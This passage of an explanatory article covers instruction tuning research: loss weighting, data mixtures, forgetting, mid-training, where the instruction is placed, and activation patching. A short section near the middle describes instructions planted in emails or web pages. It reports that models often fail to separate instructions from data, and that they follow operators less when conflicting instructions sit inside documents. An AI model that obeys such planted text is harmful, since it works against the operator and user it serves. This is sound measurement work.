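$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{request}} \log P + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log P\right]$$

$N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Ordinary instruction tuning weights request tokens at 0 and response tokens at 1, while pretraining would weight both at 1. The team tried 35 combinations of weights on five base models and three datasets, producing 525 tuned models.

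The best combination beat ordinary tuning by 6.55% on average across five benchmarks. A developer would probably gain less, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the weights using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. The best of 35 settings will usually beat any fixed setting, even if the differences are partly luck. The gains were also uneven, with nine of the 15 pairings of model and dataset improving by less than 5% and the other six by between 10% and 20%.

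On individual benchmarks, the best weight for the request was zero in 32 of 75 cases. In those cases, changing the response weight only scales the whole loss, so any benefit can't come from a better balance between request and response. Giving both parts full weight, as Shi and colleagues did, produced the best average for only one of the 15 pairings.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that higher weights on the request suited datasets with relatively long responses, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues reported. But this correlation comes from only three datasets, so it is weak evidence. The result from Shi and colleagues covers more datasets and has a plausible explanation, so the evidence for including the request in the loss is strongest when requests are long and answers are short.

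One finding from Chatterjee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the French sentence example. Ordinary tuning barely changed the average probability per token that the Llama and Gemma models gave to Tülu V2's responses, although it lowered the probability they gave to the requests. Most tokens in a long response are probably easy to predict once it has begun, even for a base model. A large change at the first few tokens, where the model either starts to answer or continues with something else, would therefore hardly affect the average.

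### How often each dataset appears

A tuning mixture can contain dozens of datasets of very different sizes. Pairs drawn at random from the whole collection come mostly from the largest datasets. Drawing equally from every dataset avoids this but repeats the smallest ones many times, and the model may memorise them.

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues used a compromise. They drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, but stopped counting at 3,000 examples. With $e_i$ examples in dataset $i$ and a cap of $K$, the share of draws from that dataset is

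$$r_i = \frac{\min(e_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(e_j, K)}$$

If three datasets have 30,000, 5,000 and 1,000 examples, a cap of 3,000 makes them count as 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so they get 43%, 43% and 14% of the draws. Without the cap, they would get 83%, 14% and 3%.

The cap changes how often the program draws from a dataset but does not limit which examples it can draw. In 7,000 draws from these three datasets, the program would pick each example in the smallest dataset once on average and each example in the largest 0.1 times. Wei and colleagues separately limited every dataset to 30,000 examples.

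This method distinguishes datasets only by size. It doesn't account for one task being harder to learn than another, or for two datasets teaching nearly the same thing. Developers often try several mixtures and compare the results, which gets expensive because each mixture needs its own training run.

In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a search that takes less compute. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each new dataset and another on the old mixture, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then blend the adapters in different proportions, measure the loss of each blend and use the results to estimate which mixture would work best. They train the full model only after making this estimate.

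One test of this used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already been instruction-tuned, and added data on using software tools, science and medicine one after another. The model averaged 60.0% accuracy across the three areas. A more elaborate method, in which the model repeatedly generates its own training data, reached 60.2% but needed about 20 times as much computation. The amount of each dataset used can therefore matter as much as a change in the training method, at least when the datasets are added in sequence.

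### Forgetting and the return of pretraining text

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the base model had. Before tuning, Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks that Shi and colleagues used. After tuning with loss on the response only, its average was lower for each of the seven training datasets, at between 45.3 and 48.8. After tuning on one selection of about 5,000 Alpaca pairs, its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks dropped from 38.8 to 26.8, while its score for safety and helpfulness rose from 42.0 to 47.7. A lower score may mean only that the model answers in a form that suits the test less well, not that it has lost the underlying knowledge.

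A more direct measure is how much the loss rises on the kinds of text the model learned earlier. Researchers call such a rise forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, give a bound on the change in the old loss $J_{\text{old}}$ from one training step on new data:

$$\Delta J_{\text{old}} \leq -\eta \, \nabla J_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{new}} + \frac{L\eta^2}{2} \lVert \nabla J_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$$

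Here $\eta$ is the step size, each gradient $\nabla$ describes how a loss responds to changes in the weights, and $L$ limits how sharply the old loss's gradient can change. The first term is negative when the old and new gradients point in similar directions, so the step may lower both losses, and positive when they point in opposite directions, so the old loss can rise. The last term grows with the size of the new gradient, so a model that fits the new data less well also risks forgetting more.

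Training also lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the new data, because each step pushes down the score of every token except the correct one. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, turns small, consistent pushes into full-sized steps. Han and colleagues reduced this effect by changing one Adam setting for the output layer, which produces the scores.

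Han and colleagues tested the change on three models, which they tuned on Alpaca or on KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. It removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting with KoAlpaca, but only 6% to 15% with the English pairs. The Korean pairs lack many of the tokens common in the English text, code and mathematics used to measure forgetting. With the English pairs, more of the forgetting came from the model's inner layers, where much of the new learning also took place. Freezing some of those layers reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less from the pairs.

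Another possible remedy is to penalise the model when its predictions move away from the base model's. When Shi and colleagues tried this with the Dolly selection, the penalty protected the base model's abilities, and the average on the 18 tasks recovered from 45.5 to 49.3. But it also preserved the base model's tendency not to answer requests. On a harder test of open-ended requests, the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4 fell from 2.28% to 0.04%, almost as low as the base model's.

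Replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining text into fine-tuning, is more selective. The model still trains on the new pairs, but part of each update directly lowers the loss on the pretraining text. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pretraining text reduces forgetting when it makes up 10% of the fine-tuning data. In their own experiments, small models that trained on one specialised dataset after another, without any old data, forgot a great deal. But replay requires access to the pretraining text, and many companies that release a model's weights don't release its training data.

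OpenAI used pretraining text at two points when it made InstructGPT. In the supervised stage, this text made up 10% of the data for the models that would go on to reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined the updates that raised the reward with updates that improved the model's predictions of pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

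The updates during reinforcement learning reduced those losses and made little difference to annotators' preferences. This result doesn't show how much the 10% helped in the supervised stage, or that training on written responses alone had caused the lower scores.

### Instruction data before fine-tuning

Developers also put instruction data into earlier training, often in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as keeping the next-token objective of pretraining but using a more selective mixture of good general text, mathematics, code, questions with answers, and instruction data. Liu and colleagues report that mid-training has taken up between 2% and 20% of training in different models.

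Tu and colleagues state that even a small share of instruction data, such as 1%, greatly reduces how much instruction tuning a model needs later and makes reinforcement learning more effective. Some of the evidence for the effect on reinforcement learning comes from an experiment in *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which investigated why Llama models improved so little when trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

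Wang and colleagues trained the model on another 20 billion tokens before starting reinforcement learning. In one version, 89% of the text came from mathematical web pages, 10% from questions with worked answers and 1% from general instruction data. The instruction data, about 200 million tokens, was drawn from instruction datasets and conversations with chatbots. They compared this version with one that had no instruction data.

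When the worked answers were short, the version with instruction data began to do better after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and its responses lengthened more steadily. When the worked answers were long, it began to do better after about 150 steps, but its performance still declined later and its responses still became far too long. Wang and colleagues plot these results but don't give the size of the difference. They tested one model on mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that 1% instruction data would have the same effect on summaries or letters.

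Their final recipe used more instruction data, which made up 10% of a second training stage of 20 billion tokens. Before any of this training, Llama-3.2-3B solved 30.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A first stage of 200 billion tokens with no general instruction data raised this to 56.0%. After the second stage, three versions with different kinds of worked answers scored between 56.1% and 64.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the instruction data was introduced. The second stage also added many worked solutions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the instruction data.

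Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from instruction data in a more controlled setting. They trained Pythia-style models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens. About two thirds of the way through, they replaced 5% of the web text with FLAN data for some models and kept the others on web text alone. They made similar comparisons with code and mathematics, then fine-tuned every model on four smaller datasets and measured the loss.

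The table shows the loss after fine-tuning for the models with 1 billion weights, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Added during mid-training | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (web text only) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| FLAN, 5% | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| Code, 20% | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |

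FLAN changed the loss by no more than 0.002 on any dataset, including LIMA, which consists of general requests and responses. Code and mathematics data each helped a lot with fine-tuning in their own subject. The mathematics data also reduced forgetting, since the model that had seen it had a lower loss on web text after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues found that data helped most when its tokens were more similar than web text to those of the later fine-tuning data. FLAN is mostly ordinary English, which may be why it made so little difference.

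This result is compatible with the one from OctoThinker. Liu and colleagues used smaller models and measured how well those models predicted written responses. They did not test whether the models answered requests before fine-tuning, or how they behaved under reinforcement learning. FLAN's short answers are also quite different from the conversations that Wang and colleagues used. A small amount of instruction data might help a model start and finish an answer without making it noticeably better at predicting the words in between.

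Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, replaced all of the pretraining text with instruction data. They collected real questions and requests from chatbot logs, search engines and online forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates. A program matched the templates to web documents that could fill the slots and supply an answer. A small language model then wrote each request and took the answer from the document, copying at least 80% of the answer directly. Another model removed the poor pairs, leaving more than a billion.

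Most of the wording in these pairs comes from people, but as with templated datasets, nobody wrote the answers in response to the requests.

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary documents and others on the same number of tokens of pairs made from those documents. On MixEval, a selection of questions from many benchmarks, training on pairs instead of documents raised the score from 17.8% to 31.7% with 23 billion tokens and from 24.0% to 33.0% with 300 billion. A language model judging answers to more open-ended requests chose the pair-trained model's answers 73.6% of the time with 23 billion tokens and 63.6% with 300 billion.

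Some of this advantage must come from the format, because the models trained on ordinary documents had never practised answering requests. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on documents followed by machine-made questions and answers. It scored 27.1% on MixEval in the larger experiment, almost six points below the model trained on pairs. But the main comparison doesn't include the usual sequence of ordinary pretraining followed by instruction tuning, so we can't tell from it whether the new method would beat that sequence.

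Training only on pairs also has drawbacks. Patel and colleagues expect their models to be worse at predicting ordinary text. The models tend to give long answers and assign a low probability to short ones, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Instruction data at this stage doesn't need the special markers of a chat format. Wang and colleagues labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", and Patel and colleagues used "Instruction" and "Answer". A model trained this way can learn that a response follows a request before fine-tuning introduces the special markers. If someone then tests it with a plain label such as "Answer", it may respond much as an instruction-tuned model would.

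Many current base models have already been trained on some instruction data, because it is now common in mid-training. A model's name or description may not mention this, which complicates experiments that use base models to measure what instruction tuning adds. The models in earlier comparisons may also have been trained on such text, since web pages contain some questions with answers, but mid-training can deliberately add hundreds of millions of tokens of it.

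## Why words placed before the input act as a task signal

A task signal is text in the prompt that changes which task a model performs on the same input. Given only "The dog runs.", a model might continue the story, translate the sentence or comment on its grammar. Putting "Translate into French:" in front makes a translation much more likely. "TL;DR:" was a task signal for GPT-2. After instruction tuning, ordinary requests work too, and in most tuning data the request comes before the input.

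### From task names to sentences

Anyone who trains one model on several tasks needs a way to mark each example's task. In decaNLP, a collection of ten tasks from 2018, McCann and colleagues wrote every task as a question about a text, such as "What is the summary?" A year later, Salesforce trained its CTRL model on texts that each began with a control code, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews", so users could choose a kind of text by typing its code. Google's T5, also from 2019, used short prefixes such as "summarize:" and "translate English to German:", and FLAN and T0 later used full sentences.

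Earlier work on framing tasks as questions also had a different purpose. Wei and colleagues note that it mostly aimed to teach a model several tasks at once, not to have it perform new ones. A fixed code for each task is enough for that. If a developer puts "17" before every English sentence that the model should translate into French, the model can learn what "17" means. But a new code, such as "18", means nothing to the model until the developer supplies examples of the new task.

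A sentence can name a task that never appeared in the tuning data, because its words also occur elsewhere. For example, a model may have been tuned on translating into French and German, and seen plenty of Welsh during pretraining. "Translate into Welsh" then combines two things the model has already learned. But this only works if the model responds to the separate words. If every example of a task begins with the same sentence, the model can treat the whole sentence as an arbitrary label, like "17".

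### How an instruction narrows down the task

We can describe an instruction as evidence about which task comes next. For an instruction $I$, an input $x$, a response $y$ and possible tasks $t$,

$$P(y \mid I, x) = \sum_t P(t \mid I, x)\,P(y \mid t, x)$$

The probability of a response is its average probability across tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the instruction and the input. The formula assumes that the instruction affects the response only through the choice of task, so "summarise in one sentence" and "summarise in three sentences" must count as different tasks.

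Bayes' theorem gives the weights. For each task, we multiply its probability before we see the instruction by the probability of seeing this instruction if that were the task. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the weights add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for the input "The dog runs." and the instruction "Translate into French:", using invented numbers.

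| Task | Probability before the instruction | Probability of the instruction under this task | Product | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| Translate | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Summarise | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.5% |

Continuing the text starts out 18 times as probable as translating it, but the instruction is 200 times more probable under translation than under continuation, so translation ends up about 11 times as probable. If "Le chien court." has a probability of 0.6 as a translation and almost zero under the other tasks, its overall probability is about 0.55.

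The same calculation can describe a base model. Requests also appear in texts where no answer follows, such as lists of requests. If we raise the probability of the instruction under "continue" from 0.001 to 0.05, the probability of translation falls to 18% and that of continuing rises to 82%. Tuning could correct this by making continuation less probable in general, or by making each request stronger evidence for the task it names.

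Chat-format markers probably have the more general effect. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for poems and found that it tended not to write any unless labels marked the user's and assistant's turns. The labels make an answer more likely to come next, even though they don't mention poems.

Solved examples also help show the model which task is meant. When Wei and colleagues added them to FLAN's prompts, scores rose on every cluster of held-out tasks, and the choice of template made less difference. The formula would predict this, because once the examples have made the task clear, the model depends less on the wording of the instruction.

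This account describes the network's behaviour and does not show what the network computes. A network could produce these probabilities without representing a list of tasks or multiplying weights assigned to them. We can also choose numbers that make the account fit almost any result. It is most useful for predicting when an instruction should matter a lot and when it should matter little.

### Training without the instructions

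During tuning, using the instruction lowers a model's loss only when the input alone doesn't determine the task. Suppose a dataset contains every English sentence twice, once with a French translation and once with a German one. Without an instruction, the model can do no better at the start of the response than give each language a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An instruction that names the language can bring this loss close to zero. If every sentence came only with a French translation, the instruction would not reduce the loss, and the model could ignore it.

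This is a reason to reverse some tasks, as FLAN's templates do. If film reviews only came with questions about sentiment, a model could learn to label anything that looked like a review. It might then label a review even when a user asks for a summary.

The training might also help because it covers many tasks, even without instructions describing them. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning two more models on the same data without natural instructions. They trained one on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by its translation, "Le chien court." For the other, they put the name of the task and dataset before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." They compared both models with FLAN by their average scores over four clusters of held-out tasks.

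The model tuned without any description did substantially worse than FLAN. But the researchers had to give it FLAN's instructions at test time, because the input alone wouldn't have specified the task. Its tuning data had contained no instructions, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar format.

The model tuned on dataset names allows a fairer comparison because the researchers tested it both with instructions and with dataset names, the format it was trained on. It did substantially worse than FLAN both times, so an unfamiliar format can't fully explain the gap. A name such as "WMT'14" may be enough to distinguish one training task from another, but the name of a new dataset often gives little information about what to do. The test doesn't show which words in FLAN's instructions made the difference, or whether a misleading instruction would have worked as well.

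A task signal can also be made of numbers. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues used prompt tuning, which places trainable lists of numbers before the input and adjusts them until the model performs a task well. They trained ten lists for each task, on tasks from clusters left out of FLAN's instruction tuning. With only 32 examples per task, FLAN often did more than 10% better than its base model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the model easier to direct by what comes before the input, even when that is a list of numbers.

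### What the position of the instruction changes

In a causal model, an instruction placed before the input can shape how the network encodes every input token. If the instruction comes last, the network has to encode the input in a way that could serve many tasks.

Putting the instruction last also has advantages, although the reasoning so far seems to favour putting it first. With an instruction of five tokens and an input of 1,000, either order allows 5,000 connections between the two. If the instruction comes first, each input token can draw on all five instruction tokens, and if it comes last, each instruction token can draw on all 1,000 input tokens. Putting the instruction last lets the network interpret it in light of the input, which could help with a phrase like "the second argument above". The response can draw on both parts in either order.

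The distance between the instruction and the response may matter too. In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out that attention tends to favour nearby tokens, so an instruction placed before a long article may have too little influence on the response. They call this problem "instruction forgetting".

They also give a mathematical argument for putting the instruction last. Using Bayes' theorem and some simplifying assumptions, they reduce the probability of the response to a different product for each order:

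$$\text{instruction last: } P(y)\,P(I \mid x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{instruction first: } P(y)\,P(x \mid I, y)$$

The second factor measures how well the input and response predict the instruction when the instruction comes last, and how well the instruction and response predict the input when the instruction comes first. Liu and colleagues conclude that putting the instruction last makes training focus more on following it.

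The argument is weaker than it looks, because Bayes' theorem allows either factorisation for either order. The difference comes from a simplification in the instruction-last version, which treats the input and response as independent when there is no instruction. But an English sentence and its French translation are related even without one. The case for putting the instruction last therefore depends on experiments.

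### Instruction first or last

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ and LLaMA models with 1.7 to 13 billion weights, once with the instruction before the input and once with it after. Each model used the same order in training and testing. For LLaMA 7B, putting the instruction last raised the BLEU score from 23.8 to 30.5 in English-to-Chinese translation and from 25.2 to 26.5 in English-to-German. For LLaMA 13B, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.2.

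The largest gain, 9.7 BLEU, was on language pairs missing from the translation training data, such as French to German, where the model had to use the language names in the instruction. But the results were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On the largest BLOOMZ model, BLEU rose slightly for all four trained pairs, while COMET, another measure of translation quality, fell slightly for all four.

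Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Design Engineering*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned six models with 7 billion weights to judge the sentiment of Chinese customer reviews towards aspects such as price, hygiene and parking. The models did better with the instruction first, both on the aspects in their training data and on new ones, and did worst with no instruction. However, they made more formatting errors with the instruction first, especially on new aspects.

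The results may differ because one project had models write translations in several directions, while the other had them fill in a list of sentiment labels. Both projects trained models on the order they later tested, so the results show which order is easier to learn, not how an existing assistant responds when a user changes the order.

In *BAMBOO*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested existing instruction-tuned models on long texts. The table shows accuracy on two tasks that use meeting transcripts. In one, the model names the speaker of the final remark, and in the other, it answers multiple-choice questions. The shorter prompts have up to 4,000 tokens and the longer ones up to 16,000.

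| Model | Task | Shorter, instruction first | Shorter, instruction last | Longer, instruction first | Longer, instruction last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-16k | Name the speaker | 45.0% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| LongChat | Name the speaker | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 19.0% |
| ChatGPT-16k | Answer questions | 73.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| LongChat | Answer questions | 37.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 34.0% |
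| ChatGLM2 | Answer questions | 46.0% | 63.0% | 34.0% | 61.0% |

With the instruction first, performance often fell as the text got longer. LongChat did better with the instruction first on shorter prompts and last on longer ones. Each dataset has only about 100 items at each length, so small differences mean little. Placing the instruction at both ends was rarely best but usually came close.

The format of the speaker task may explain why ChatGPT-16k did so much better on it with the instruction first. Each line of the transcript gives a remark followed by "said by" and a name, and the last name is missing. If the instruction comes first, the prompt probably ends where the name belongs, so the answer is also the natural continuation of the document. An instruction at the end interrupts this pattern. For questions about a meeting, the instruction includes the question, so an answer naturally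 follows it.

Later tests mostly favour putting the instruction after a long input. In *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), people rated answers from Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5. When the developer's instruction came after the document instead of before it, the score for following the instruction rose from 3.72 to 4.63 for Llama and from 4.26 to 4.60 for GPT-4o. The difference was larger for longer documents. The user's question was always at the end, and the scores for answering it changed much less.

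In *MGAL* (2026), models had to choose sentences to fill blanks in long documents. Moving the instruction improved accuracy on blanks near it and reduced accuracy on distant ones. So even when the instruction comes last, much of the input can be too far away to benefit from it.

The instruction's position matters less when the input already makes the task clear. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports tests on AIME, a mathematics competition, with an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. Moving this instruction changed scores by less than two percentage points, and scores were usually higher when it came after the problem. A competition problem is clearly meant to be solved, so the instruction only had to specify the method and format.

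Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same contrast within one study. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on short texts, such as single sentences from film reviews, and on harder reasoning questions. Moving the instruction ahead of the text lowered accuracy in all ten comparisons on short texts. On film reviews, Gemma-3-4B fell from 92.3% to 48.8%, about chance, while Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 89.7% to 83.2%. Scores on the reasoning questions changed little.

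Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a lone sentence as something to continue, while a full question indicates what it requires. In terms of the sum over tasks, the question has already made one task much more probable than the rest. They did not test this explanation, and the prompts differed in wording as well as position. One of the three prompts in the comparison group also included solved examples.

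Solved examples may work best in a different position from instructions. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compared four positions for examples in ten open models. Examples near the beginning of the prompt generally gave higher and more stable accuracy than examples near the end, though no position was best for every task.

An instruction can therefore act as a task signal before or after the input. On this evidence, putting the instruction after a long document is safer. However, GPT-4o and Llama 3 are no longer current, and Karmakar and Chatterjee tested only small models, so today's strongest models may be less sensitive to the order.

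### How the prompt's influence fades

The words already in a response also indicate the task. Suppose "Le" has a probability of 0.6 at the start of a French translation and 0.001 under any other task. After the model produces "Le", the probability that the task in the earlier example is translation rises from 91% to more than 99.9%. The instruction should therefore matter most for the first few tokens.

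Marklová and colleagues measured this effect using poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The model wrote the first 100 tokens of each poem after a request such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog." The researchers then calculated the probability of the same tokens after a reworded request for a poem, and after a prompt that presented the poem and asked the model to rate it.

Rewording the request changed each token's probability by 0.010 on average, while asking for a rating changed it by 0.034. In a curve fitted to the results, the effect of asking for a rating fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. With both kinds of prompt, the model predicts a poem about a hedgehog, so replacing the request with one for a recipe would presumably have a much larger effect at the start.

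The effect doesn't necessarily disappear. Marklová and colleagues used more prompts and found a similar decline in five models, but in two of them, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, asking for a rating still had a clearly larger effect than rewording the request. They stopped measuring at 100 tokens, which is too early to show what happens later in an essay.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looked inside the network instead. Xiang placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how much the network's internal numbers still differed as the text went on. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

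$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, then ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Two unrelated sentences left a larger difference than two sentences that varied by one word, but it faded at about the same rate.

A prompt's influence fades partly because later tokens dilute the attention it receives. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 30-token prompt would receive half of it after 30 more tokens, but only 3% after 970. When Xiang increased the attention to the prompt to compensate, most of the fading disappeared.

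These measurements don't show that instructions lose their effect on a model at the same rate. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights and had only been pretrained. Most of the prompts were ordinary sentences, and the text that followed was unrelated to them, so the prompts were of little use in predicting it.

A response that follows an instruction can also preserve the instruction's effect. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect the prompt's genre or details. Once a model has written a paragraph in French, that paragraph makes more French likely, even if the prompt itself has little influence left.

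Fading can still affect how well a model follows an instruction. Xiang told two small instruction-tuned models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. The smaller model wrote entirely in French in 31% of its outputs, and increasing its attention to the instruction raised this to 94%. A similar change to the larger model raised its share from 84% to at least 94%, but the model also discussed the instruction itself in more of its outputs.

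Some instructions are probably more vulnerable than this one. Every French sentence in a response shows which language to continue in, but a response that omits a price contains no sign that the price must stay out.

### When the input is itself a request

Suppose a user wants a French translation and types "Translate: What is the capital of France?" The right response is "Quelle est la capitale de la France ?", but "Paris" would be a natural reply to the question alone. This case is harder than "The dog runs." because the input is strong evidence for a different task, answering the question.

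Suppose the question alone gives answering a probability of 0.90, translating 0.01 and everything else 0.09. If the instruction is again 200 times as probable under translation as under the other tasks, the sum over tasks gives translation only 67% and answering 30%. The same instruction gave translation 91% when the input was a plain statement.

Tuning data can teach a model to distinguish an instruction from the text it applies to if it includes examples like the earlier one, in which an annotator translated "Can you send me the report by Friday?" without replying to it. But if such examples are rare, a model that answers every question it sees will have only a slightly higher loss. It could learn the right response to most training examples without learning the distinction.

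The markers of a chat format don't separate the instruction from the input here, since both are in the user's turn. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the prompt as the first segment of the token sequence, with no special status once generation starts. Quotation marks or a label such as "Text:" can show where the input begins, but the model has to interpret these tokens too, and they don't prevent it from treating the input as an instruction.

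The same problem arises when an assistant summarises an email that contains a request, or reads a web page where someone has planted an instruction. Researchers can measure it by inserting a small request with an easy-to-recognise answer into the input, then checking whether that answer appears in the response. Models generally do not separate instructions from data reliably in such tests.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested a related problem with conflicting instructions in 50 scenarios that involved using tools and writing files. The instructions came from the operator (the business that deploys the assistant) and from other sources, such as a user's request, a file and a page of saved notes. When each instruction appeared alone, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator in 76% to 85% of cases. When the same instructions appeared inside realistic documents, the models did so in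 only 46% to 70%. For one large Qwen 3.5 model, the rate fell from 47% to 15%, and the model became more likely to follow whichever instruction came last. The documents also made the prompts longer, which could explain part of the change.

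## How an instruction is represented inside the model

A model asked for the antonym of "hot" should answer "cold", and a model asked for its comparative form should answer "hotter". The adjective is the same in both prompts, so the network must represent the difference between the instructions internally. Researchers look for this difference in the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token in every layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with the prompt, and researchers can record, copy or overwrite them.

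### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Activations may contain information about the task that the network never uses. Activation patching tests whether the information affects the answer. For the antonym task, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by "hot". Save the activations of one instruction token after one layer.
2. Run the model on "hot" with only a meaningless filler token in front. Note how highly the model ranks "cold" among all possible next tokens.
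3. Run the second prompt again, but at the chosen layer, overwrite the filler token's activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers continue from there.
4. Check whether "cold" has moved up the ranking.

The last two runs differ only in the inserted activations, so these must have caused any rise in the probability of "cold". But a rise doesn't prove that the activations represent "antonym", because activations that made any adjective more likely would also make "cold" more likely. A stricter test is to insert activations from the comparative instruction and check whether the probability of "hotter" rises instead.

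### The end of the instruction

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, applied this method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. At each size, they compared the base model with a version trained with supervised fine-tuning and another that also had preference training. In one pair of tasks, the model had to give an adjective's antonym or its comparative form, and in another, an animal's typical colour or whether the animal can fly. The tasks in each pair used the same inputs, so the right answer for a given input depended only on the instruction.

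Bigoulaeva and colleagues saved the activations of the instruction's last token, which was always a full stop or a colon, and called them instruction vectors. These activations can't depend on the input, an adjective or animal that comes after the instruction, so if they help the model to answer, the network must have gathered information about the task at that token before reaching the input.

They scored each patch by how much it changed the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth. The table shows the largest average gain from patching one or two layers.

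| Task | 1B base | 1B supervised | 1B preference-trained | 7B base | 7B supervised | 7B preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative form | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Typical colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whether it can fly | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.14 could mean that the answer always rose from far down the ranking to seventh place, or that it jumped to first place in one case out of seven. Either way, the patch gave the model useful information but was a poor substitute for the full instruction.

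The method worked less well on harder tasks. In one, the model had to judge whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, and no patch of one or two layers gained more than 0.01 in any of the six models. The raw score of the right answer rose, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that activations with large values can raise the scores of all tokens.

### Patching two layers together

Some layers had much more effect in combination. In the smaller base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17 on the flying task. Neither layer alone was among the ten best patches, the weakest of which gained 0.05, so the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate ones:

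$$\text{effect}(i \text{ and } j) > \text{effect}(i) + \text{effect}(j)$$

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and report that it holds for all their models and tasks, but their figures include exceptions. In the smaller preference-trained model, patching layer 0 gained 0.10 on the antonym task and patching layer 3 gained 0.11, but patching both gained only 0.07. The layers clearly interact, but they can interfere with as well as reinforce each other.

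The interaction may arise partly because the patched prompt contains no instruction, so after a patch at layer 4, the filler token has no instruction words to draw on in layers 5 to 8. A second patch at layer 8 supplies any information the original full stop gathered from those words in these layers. A researcher who tests one layer at a time can miss layers that matter only in combination.

### What base models already distinguish

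Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether different wordings of an instruction lead to similar activations. They collected 200 rephrasings of the instruction for each of eight tasks, and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activations of the last instruction token. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, so it can succeed only if the activations for different tasks are neatly separated. The probe identified the task for more than 98% of new rephrasings, in both base and tuned models.

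The high accuracy is partly due to easy examples. Most ways of asking for an antonym probably contain the word "antonym" or "opposite", and the probe could succeed if the model's representation of the full stop merely reflected the words before it. Even so, the result shows that the base model has information about which task a simple request names, although it doesn't reliably act on it. A lack of this information therefore doesn't explain why base models often fail to answer such requests.

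### From the instruction vector to the answer

Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens in different ways. Information from the end of an instruction can therefore reach the answer along many paths, each through a different sequence of heads. To trace these paths, Bigoulaeva and colleagues approximated each layer as a linear operation for the given prompt, then calculated how much each path contributed to the score of the right answer.

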